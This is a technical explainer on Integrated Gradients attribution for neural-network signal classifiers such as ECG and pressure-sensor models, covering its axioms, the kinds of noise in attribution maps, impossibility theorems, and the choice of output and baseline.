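# Integrated Gradients on signals: its axioms, its noise and ways of smoothing it

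## What Integrated Gradients computes

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given one input, such as a photograph or a stretch of sensor readings, it gives each pixel or reading a number for its contribution to the output. These numbers add up to the difference between the output on that input and the output on a reference input, called the baseline. For a signal, the baseline is often a recording of all zeros. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form and applied it to images, text and molecules. Other researchers have since applied it to signals, including electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). On signals the results are often noisy, and retraining the same network can change them.

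### The model, its gradient and the map

*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses a network that assigns each window of sensor data to one of six classes. A window has 37 channels and 150 time steps, and each of its 5,550 numbers is a feature. In ECG work, *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) likewise treats each pairing of a lead (one electrical view of the heart) with a time point as a feature. This grid of channels or leads by time points can be written as a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the model is a function $f$ that turns the list into one number, such as the score for one of the six classes.

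A model is differentiable if a very small change in a feature changes the output in proportion. The constant of proportionality for feature $i$ is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all features. Deep-learning software routinely computes gradients because training depends on them. For the pressure window, the gradient is also a grid of 37 by 150 numbers.

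An attribution map has that shape too, with one signed number per channel and time point for how much that reading contributed to one prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual display as a heatmap with red for features that raise the chosen output and blue for features that lower it.

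### Why the gradient is not enough

If the gradient itself is used as the map, it can rank inputs differently from their actual contributions to the output. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which people have long inspected to see what matters. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more to the prediction if it goes into the second investment. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000, and the second only $10,000.

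Gradient times input computes each feature's contribution by multiplying the feature's value by its derivative, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues trace the method to *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). It is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, but it can fail badly for a network, even one with a single input feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

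$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. At $x = 0$ the ReLU term is 1, so $f = 0$. At $x = 0.5$ it is 0.5, so $f = 0.5$. At $x = 1$ the term reaches zero and $f = 1$, and for every larger $x$ it stays at zero, so $f$ stays at 1. The graph is a ramp with slope 1 followed by a plateau.

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and since there is only one feature, that feature must account for all of the rise. But the input is on the plateau, where the derivative is 0. The gradient therefore assigns the feature an attribution of 0, and so does gradient times input, since $2 \times 0 = 0$. This problem, where the gradient doesn't reflect a feature's contribution because the output has levelled off, is usually called saturation.

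Saturation is common in real networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the score that Inception, an image classifier, gave to its top class. The score levelled off for every image, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the final conversion to probabilities levelled off too, so that conversion did not cause the saturation. In one photograph of a camera, the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.994 to 0.997, so the prediction did not need those pixels despite their large gradients.

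### The formula

IG collects derivatives all the way from the baseline to the input, so the ramp counts as well as the plateau. With $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The first factor, $x_i - x'_i$, is the difference between this reading and its baseline value. If the baseline is zero, the factor equals the reading.

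Inside the integral, $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight path from baseline to input. It equals the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real window at $\alpha = 1$. With a zero baseline, the point at $\alpha = 0.3$ is the whole window at 30% of its amplitude. All channels and time points move from baseline to input together, which matters because the derivative for one reading generally depends on the values of the others.

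Because $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$ along the path. The attribution of feature $i$ is therefore its difference from the baseline times this average.

For the ramp-and-plateau function, the path is $0 + \alpha(2 - 0) = 2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 in the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 in the second half. (There is no derivative at the kink, but a single point does not affect an average.) The mean slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so IG gives $2 \times ½ = 1$, the function's whole rise. This is an example of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

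Software cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the derivative at evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With 101 points, the estimate is 0.99.

With a zero baseline, gradient times input and IG both multiply the reading by a slope. Gradient times input uses the slope at the end of the path, while IG uses the average slope over the path, so they agree whenever the slope is constant, as in a linear model. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve attribution methods on ECG classifiers of single heartbeats. Maps from gradient times input correlated moderately with those from IG and other methods that use a baseline, but not with maps of the gradient alone. Multiplying by the signal shifts the attribution towards the tall deflections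 of the heartbeat.

The multiplication also has a drawback, which IG shares. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is coded as zero, a map of this kind can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it. Likewise, if a network detects a missed heartbeat from a stretch of recording that lies exactly at zero, and the baseline is also zero, IG attributes zero to every time point in that stretch.

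The attributions that IG has accumulated by any point on the path add up to the rise in output up to that point. The Inception network's output had levelled off by $\alpha = 0.2$ for most images, so most of the total attribution comes from very dark versions of the photograph. If a sensor network saturated as early, most of its attribution would come from recordings scaled to a fifth of their real amplitude or less, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

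### Where the method came from

The name "integrated gradients" dates from the 2016 paper, and the 2017 paper added the argument from axioms for which the method is now known. The mathematics is older. In 1974, Aumann and Shapley proposed a rule for splitting the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands, a problem economists had long studied. The rule scales all demands up together from zero to their full level, averages each participant's marginal cost along the way, and charges the participant that average for every unit demanded. If the cost is replaced with the model's output and the demands with the features, the rule is IG with a zero baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also mention a 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan that applied such path integrals to small polynomials.

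The baseline and the straight path are choices, and different choices give different maps. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the methods that divide a prediction among features and concluded that all of them depend on such assumptions, so a map can be interpreted only together with its assumptions. The aerodynamics study also cautions that IG describes how the output responds to changes in the input, and does not identify a unique physical cause.

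### Three meanings of noise

Researchers often call attribution maps noisy, and they mean at least three different things by it.

One is *jaggedness*, where the attribution within a single map changes rapidly between neighbouring time points, often flipping sign. One model and one input are enough to see it. Smilkov and colleagues described the equivalent in images, scattered pixels that seem to light up at random, and cautioned that nobody can tell in advance whether such scatter is an artefact or a true picture of how the network works. For ECGs, Kelly and Blake (2026), in *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy*, measured how evenly a map's power spreads over all frequencies, a scale on which white noise scores highest. GradientSHAP, a close relative of IG, averaged 9.16 bits over 1,000 recordings. Grad-CAM averaged 1.07, but its maps were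 almost bound to be smooth because it stretched just six values over 3,600 samples. On an example of a premature beat, GradientSHAP's highest peaks fell inside the region that a human expert needs for the diagnosis, while Grad-CAM missed it.

*Input stability* is how little the map changes when someone adds slight noise to the input. To assess it, we compare two maps from the same model, one for the original recording and one for a nearly identical copy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known failure in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues called an explanation fragile if one can construct an input that looks the same and gets the same prediction but has a substantially different map.

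*Seed agreement* is how similar the maps for the same input are when a model is retrained from a different random start. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses and correlated the maps across the ten. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65, although all the networks classified well. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and measured the overlap of the top-ranked features for four attribution methods, including IG. Different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap on tabular data, but the source of randomness mattered less on images. Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the attribution method is flawed, because two networks with the same accuracy may depend on different parts of the signal.

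A small example shows how much the three can differ. Take the linear model $f = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + \dots$ and a signal in which every reading is 1. With a zero baseline, the IG map is +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, which is as jagged as a map can be. But adding 0.01 to one reading changes the map by 0.01 at that point and nowhere else, and if the training problem has a single best solution, every seed that reaches it produces the same map. The map is also correct, and a moving average over time would hide what the model computes by flattening the map almost to zero.

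The opposite case, in which the maps are smooth but disagree, is at least as troublesome in practice. Suppose one ECG network depends mainly on the tall spike of the heartbeat, and a retrained copy depends mainly on the gentler wave that follows. A filter can smooth both attribution maps, but their peaks stay in place, so the maps still disagree.

Measurements on image networks suggest the same, though less clearly. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) propose the noise level within a map as a proxy for input stability that takes little computation. Among other methods, they tested SmoothGrad, the remedy of Smilkov and colleagues, which averages the maps of several copies of the input with random noise added. SmoothGrad had less noise within the map than IG on all six ImageNet networks in their main comparison. On one of them,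 ResNet101, it scored 10.1 against 6.6 on a logarithmic scale where higher is cleaner. But its relative input stability on the same network was much worse, 102 against 30, where lower is better. That measure divides the change in the map by the map's own size. Without the division, SmoothGrad did better than IG, 0.14 against 0.69, so part of its advantage may be that its maps contain smaller numbers. On four of the other five networks, SmoothGrad also did better than IG on the relative measure, sometimes only slightly. Less noise within the map often came with better stability, but the ResNet101 result shows that one cannot substitute for the other.

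High agreement across seeds can be misleading. In the ECG study, SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient reached a correlation of 0.82 across seeds, the highest of the twelve methods. When Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer, the IG maps lost nearly all resemblance to the originals, as they should, but the SmoothGrad maps kept some. Part of the SmoothGrad maps' agreement must therefore come from something other than what the networks learned, most likely the ECG itself or the architecture, which all ten networks shared.

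## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that reliably distinguishes a faulty attribution method from a network that computes something odd. For instance, if scrambling the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the reason may be that the network never saw such images in training. They therefore argued for IG from axioms, properties that an attribution method should have whatever the network.

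### The six axioms

- *Completeness*, introduced above: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- *The sensitivity axiom*: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- *The dummy property*, which the 2017 paper lists as Sensitivity(b): a feature on which the model does not depend gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
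- *Linearity*: the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

IG has the dummy property because the derivative for an unused feature is zero along the whole path. It is linear because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, and averaging along the path preserves this. So if a hospital averages the outputs of ten ECG networks, the IG map for the average is the average of the ten maps, provided they all use the same baseline. Symmetry holds because two interchangeable features with equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input stay equal along the straight line between them, so their derivatives are equal there too.

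Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function, and not on how the network computes it. Some methods lack this property. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are the same. When $x_1$ is smaller, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are zero. The two networks therefore compute the same function, and at the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation give different maps for the two networks. Both methods pass the output back through the layers using finite differences instead of derivatives, and finite differences generally don't follow the chain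 rule.

### Why the attributions add up

To prove completeness, let $h(\alpha) = f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$ be the output at each point of the path. As $\alpha$ grows, feature $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $h'$ from 0 to 1 is $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. If we integrate the right-hand side term by term instead, the $i$-th term is exactly $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. Hence

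$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus holds only under certain conditions, and a ReLU network has kinks where it is not differentiable. The 2017 paper assumed only that the output is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that this assumption is too weak. For example, Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

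Their own proof assumes that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input (the Lipschitz condition), which common deep networks satisfy. It also assumes that derivatives exist at almost every point of the path itself. The second assumption can fail even for a function as simple as $\max(x_1, x_2)$. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path runs along the line where the two features tie, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on it and IG is undefined.

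The sensitivity axiom follows from completeness. Suppose the input and baseline differ only in feature $k$, and their outputs differ. For every other feature, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so its attribution is zero. By completeness, the attribution of feature $k$ must then equal $f(x) - f(x')$, which is not zero.

This argument depends on the form of the IG formula as well as on completeness. A method that always assigned the entire change in output to the first reading would be complete, but it would violate the sensitivity axiom whenever only another reading changed. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) made this correction in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Sarpong and Commey still state that completeness implies sensitivity for attribution methods in general, which is too strong.

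### The claim that only IG will do

Many methods could satisfy a list of axioms, so Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is the only sensible one. Their argument uses *path methods*, which generalise IG by allowing any path $\gamma$ from baseline to input:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\, dt .$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claimed that only path methods always satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance, and that among path methods only the straight-line path preserves symmetry.

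The product $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), shows why symmetry favors the straight-line path. The attribution of $x_1$ is $\int x_2\, dx_1$, the area under the path in the unit square, and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas always sum to 1, as completeness requires. The straight diagonal gives each feature ½, but the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives them ⅓ and ⅔, although the two features are interchangeable. For any path on which two coordinates differ, the general proof constructs a function that behaves like this product in the gap between them and is constant elsewhere, so that the two features get unequal attributions.

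Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged one exception in their 2017 paper. If a method may average over several paths, the Shapley–Shubik rule also satisfies every axiom. This rule switches the features one at a time from baseline to input value, in every possible order, and averages the changes in output. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, builds on the same idea. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because the smaller feature determines the output all along the path. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", and argued against Shapley–Shubik mainly because of the computation it requires.

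The symmetry argument also has a gap, because the axiom applies only when two features equal each other in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that takes the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and it never violates symmetry. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to prefer it. But two readings in a real recording seldom have exactly the same value, so the axiom does not constrain the path for most pairs of time points.

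Lundstrom and colleagues found a larger gap in the claim about path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken the result from Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature grows, so negative attributions must be possible, and the theorem does not apply.

Their counterexample again uses $f = x_1 x_2$, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). In the first step, the output stays at 0 because $x_1$ is zero. In the second, it rises by 1, which is attributed to $x_1$, and in the third it falls by 1, which is attributed to $x_2$. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, although $x_2$ has the same value in the input and the baseline. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no *monotone* path, on which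 each feature moves in only one direction, could produce a negative attribution here, and neither could any average of such paths. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, so the claim as borrowed is false.

Loops in the path make this worse. For the same product and the input (1, 1), a path that first goes $n$ times around the edge of the square gives attributions of $0.5 + n$ and $0.5 - n$. With $n = 1000$, these are 1000.5 and −999.5, which still sum to the correct total of 1.

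Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. They proved that, for smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition. Shapley–Shubik is also such an average, so these four axioms do not single out IG.

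### The characterisations of 2023

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that several sets of axioms each leave IG as the only option. Each set needs at least one property beyond the original six.

*Affine scale invariance* means that changing a feature's units, such as converting a temperature channel from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions if the model and baseline are adjusted to match. For a path method, this means every path must be a stretched copy of the method's path from all zeros to all ones. On that path every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1, so symmetry applies to any two features and the path must be straight. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found.

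*Proportionality* requires that, when a model's output depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each attribution be proportional to the feature's value. Investors in a common fund split the return in the same way, according to how much each put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom fits investments more obviously than machine learning.

*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if one model's derivative for feature $i$ is nowhere larger than another model's derivative for feature $j$, then the attribution of $i$ per unit of change from the baseline is no larger than that of $j$.

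The last route starts from products of powers. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at the input (2, 2), IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output because 100 of the product's 101 factors are $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits the output evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. A method is IG if it follows the IG rule for all such products and its maps for a model's Taylor approximations converge to its map for the model.

| Candidates | Models covered | Axioms that leave only IG |
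|---|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Smooth and ReLU networks | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Smooth and ReLU networks | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Smooth networks; ReLU networks if non-decreasing positivity is added | Completeness, linearity, dummy property, symmetric monotonicity |
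| All methods with a baseline | Smooth networks only | The rule for products of powers, convergence of Taylor approximations |

These results strongly support IG, but only for someone who wants the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They note that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property, and they expect some applications to need axioms that exclude IG.

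### A jagged map that satisfies every axiom

None of these axioms requires neighbouring time points to have similar attributions. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two neighbouring readings, and let the model be

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2) = 11x_1 - 9x_2 .$$

The sum responds to the level of the signal and the difference responds to a steep slope, as many learned filters do. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives 11 and −9. They add up to the change in output, 2, so completeness holds. Like the map of the alternating linear model earlier, this one is jagged but correct, because raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 1.1 and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.9.

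By linearity, the attribution map is the sum of (1, 1) from the level term and (10, −10) from the slope term. The slope term adds nothing to the output because the two readings are equal, but it accounts for most of the map. Completeness constrains only the total, so large attributions of opposite sign can cancel without affecting it.

Any method that satisfies linearity, the dummy property and completeness must give this map, (11, −9). Linearity makes the map for $f$ equal to 11 times the map for the model $x_1$ minus 9 times the map for the model $x_2$. The dummy property and completeness make the map for $x_1$ alone (1, 0) and the map for $x_2$ alone (0, 1). The smoother map (1, 1) also sums to 2, but a method that returned it would break linearity or the dummy property.

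The axioms also don't guarantee that similar inputs get similar attributions. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99), because $x_1$ is the larger feature all along the path. At (0.99, 1) it gives (0, 1). The inputs are almost identical and the output is 1 both times, but the whole attribution moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that for networks with ReLU or max functions, the change in an IG map may not be bounded by any fixed multiple of the change in the input.

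A smooth model limits how fast its attributions can change with the input. If the derivative for feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feature's range has width $w$, then $\mathrm{IG}_i$ changes by at most $M + wL/2$ per unit of distance. This bound is lower when gradients are smaller and change more slowly.

Networks retrained with different seeds usually compute different functions, so implementation invariance does not guarantee that their attributions agree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable.

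### The impossibility theorem

For the linear model above, the attributions correctly predict what happens when a reading changes. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for realistic networks, such predictions from IG maps can be no better than guessing.

The theorem concerns a user who looks at the attribution of one feature and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the present input. For example, the user may want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether it reacts to the feature at all. The user has a success rate for each description, defined as the worst case over all models that fit that description. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, fair or biased, gets two rates that sum to 1. According to the theorem, if the attribution method is complete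 and linear, the two rates can never sum to more than 1, however the user reads the attribution.

"Linear" here is narrower than the linearity axiom. It applies only to models whose output is a sum of one-feature functions, and it requires each feature to get the attribution it would get on its own. IG and SHAP both satisfy this condition.

The first assumption is that the baseline value of the feature lies outside the neighbourhood in question. With a zero baseline and a question about changes of up to 0.1, this holds for readings above 0.1 or below −0.1. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour being studied near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

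One feature is enough to see how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models made of straight segments:

- Model A goes from 0.5 at $x = 0$ to 0.9 at $x = 0.9$, and then up to 1.1 at $x = 1.1$.
- Model B goes from 0.5 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, and then down to 0.9 at $x = 1.1$.

Both models output 1 at the input and 0.5 at the baseline, so by completeness both attributions are 0.5. But if the reading rises slightly, A's output rises and B's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gets that number as its attribution. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a zero attribution imply that the model ignores the feature.

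This is a worst-case result, and training might not produce the models that cause the problem. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues drew random models of the form $ax^n - x$ and proved that, for certain baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and computing maps for 20 test examples per network. They tested whether the maps could be used to tell which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to a feature. IG and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

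None of the eight datasets contained signals. The image results are probably more relevant to signals than the tabular ones, since a single time point is more like a pixel than a column such as income. However, the image test changed only ten sampled pixels per example, one at a time.

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. For a small enough change in a feature, the plain gradient describes the model's response perfectly, while methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can still fail. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature.

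This last approach has a guarantee when the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. If a change of up to $\delta$ in the feature can move the output by $\varepsilon$, $n$ random trials detect this with probability at least $1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon/L\delta)^n$, and they never give a false positive. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a probability of at least 92% for one feature. Testing each reading separately in a window of 5,550 would then take about 28,000 runs of the model. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the paper's own example with ten features needs roughly 20,000.

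*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies to very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. Attributing to whole groups of features avoids this limit, which is relevant to signals because neighbouring readings are usually correlated.

### Fair division or forecast

Defenders of IG can reply that the theorem tests the method on a task it was not designed for. The axioms come from cost sharing, where they define a fair division of a total. A participant's share of the bill does not predict how the bill would change if the participant asked for slightly more. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution, which divides up one prediction, from a causal effect, which is the change an intervention would produce. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026), which studies how to credit contributors to a joint result, also distinguishes its question from impossibility results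 about explaining models.

On the plateau of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a small change in the feature has no effect, but the sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero attribution. A method that satisfies this axiom therefore cannot also predict the effect of small changes. IG also does not predict what happens when a feature returns to its baseline value. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, IG gives each feature ½, yet setting either one to zero removes the entire output of 1. IG cannot attribute the full 1 to both features because its attributions must sum to the change in output.

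This defence is hard to reconcile with how Sundararajan and colleagues justified the baseline, which was by the counterfactual intuition that people blame a cause by imagining its absence. It also conflicts with how users read the maps, since they do treat them as forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. If the maps are only divisions, that inference is invalid, and so is the step from an ECG map to the claim that the diagnosis would change if a highlighted wave were different. "Fair" also needs a definition, since IG and Shapley–Shubik are both fair by the original axioms and still divide $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently.

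## Setting up the computation on a signal: output, baseline and number of steps

The axioms don't specify which model output to explain or which baseline to compare the signal with. They also assume an exact integral, which software has to approximate with a finite number of steps. The choice of output, baseline and number of steps affects the attribution map.

### Raw score or probability

A classification network usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

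$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

IG can explain either the logit $z_c$ or the probability $y_c$, but the two maps differ. Lerma and Lucas (2023) work out how their gradients are related in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* One way to write their result is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} = y_c \sum_{k} y_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

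The probability therefore responds only to differences between the classes, and it responds less as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, the formula reduces to $y_1(1-y_1)$ times the difference between the two logit derivatives. The factor $y_1(1-y_1)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at 0.99.

The plain gradient of a confident prediction can therefore be close to zero, which is another case of saturation. IG avoids this, but the factor still determines how much each part of the path contributes. Suppose the difference between the two logits rises steadily from −10 at the baseline to 10 at the input. The probability then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 while the difference goes from about −2.2 to 2.2. With a zero baseline, 80% of the attribution would come from copies of the signal scaled to between 39% and 61% of its real amplitude. If IG explains the difference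 between the logits instead, every part of the path contributes equally.

The main argument for probabilities is that logits can change without affecting the classification. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. A network could therefore raise all its logits whenever one electrode records a large voltage. That electrode would get a large attribution in the logit map even though it doesn't favor one class over another, and it would get none in the probability map. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that such an addition can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss.

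Lerma and Lucas conclude that two training runs could yield classifiers with identical probabilities but very different logit maps. Some of the disagreement between retrained networks could therefore come from a part of the logits that never affects a prediction. Their claim that IG must use probabilities to remain independent of the implementation goes a little too far, because implementation invariance only requires equal maps for equal functions, and the two networks compute different logits. But someone who cares about the classification has good reason to want equal maps here.

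Many researchers use logits anyway. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, explain the logit so that the softmax does not mix the gradients of different classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some evidence for logits from images. It plants trigger patterns in images, so that the pixels behind a prediction are known, and finds that methods that integrate gradients perform better on logits than on probabilities.

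A difference between two logits, $z_c - z_k$, avoids both problems. Anything added to all logits cancels, and the gradient has no factor that vanishes when the network is certain. By linearity, its map is the map for $z_c$ minus the map for $z_k$, and it shows why the network favors class $c$ over class $k$. With more than two classes, one can instead subtract the average of all the logits from $z_c$. Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as another option. It is also unaffected by anything added to all logits, but its gradient still shrinks as the probability approaches 1. In their preliminary tests of other attribution methods, its maps seldom looked different from those for the probability.

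### A flat line as the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself and not just a change in it. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed distortion may score zero for "elephant", but a map computed with this photograph as the baseline would also contain traces of the microscope.

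For signal classifiers, the first condition is often impossible to meet for every class. The probabilities of "patient" and "healthy" sum to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more at any baseline. If a network gives a flat-line baseline a 90% probability of being healthy and a real recording 99%, the map for "healthy" explains only the difference of 9 percentage points. It is worth running the model on the baseline before computing any map.

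The usual baseline is a signal of zeros, but what zero means depends on how the data were prepared. A common method subtracts each channel's mean over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, so the baseline is a flat line at the channel's average value. The wireless ECG study mentioned earlier instead scales the recordings to between 0 and 1, so an all-zero baseline would be a flat line at the lowest value.

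*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits in the same way. One expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, so zero is black for the first and white for the second. IG gives different maps for the two networks when the baseline is zero, but the maps agree when the baseline is a black image coded for each network. It is therefore safer to define the baseline in physical units, such as millivolts, and then preprocess it in the same way as the recordings.

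A flat line has another drawback, which the next section takes up: the attribution is zero wherever the signal crosses it.

### Random noise and averages over real signals

Random noise with the same mean and spread as the data is closer to a real recording than a flat line is, but it adds noise to the attribution map. For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so it varies with the random baseline value $x'_i$. Averaging the maps from 100 independent noise baselines would make this random variation ten times smaller.

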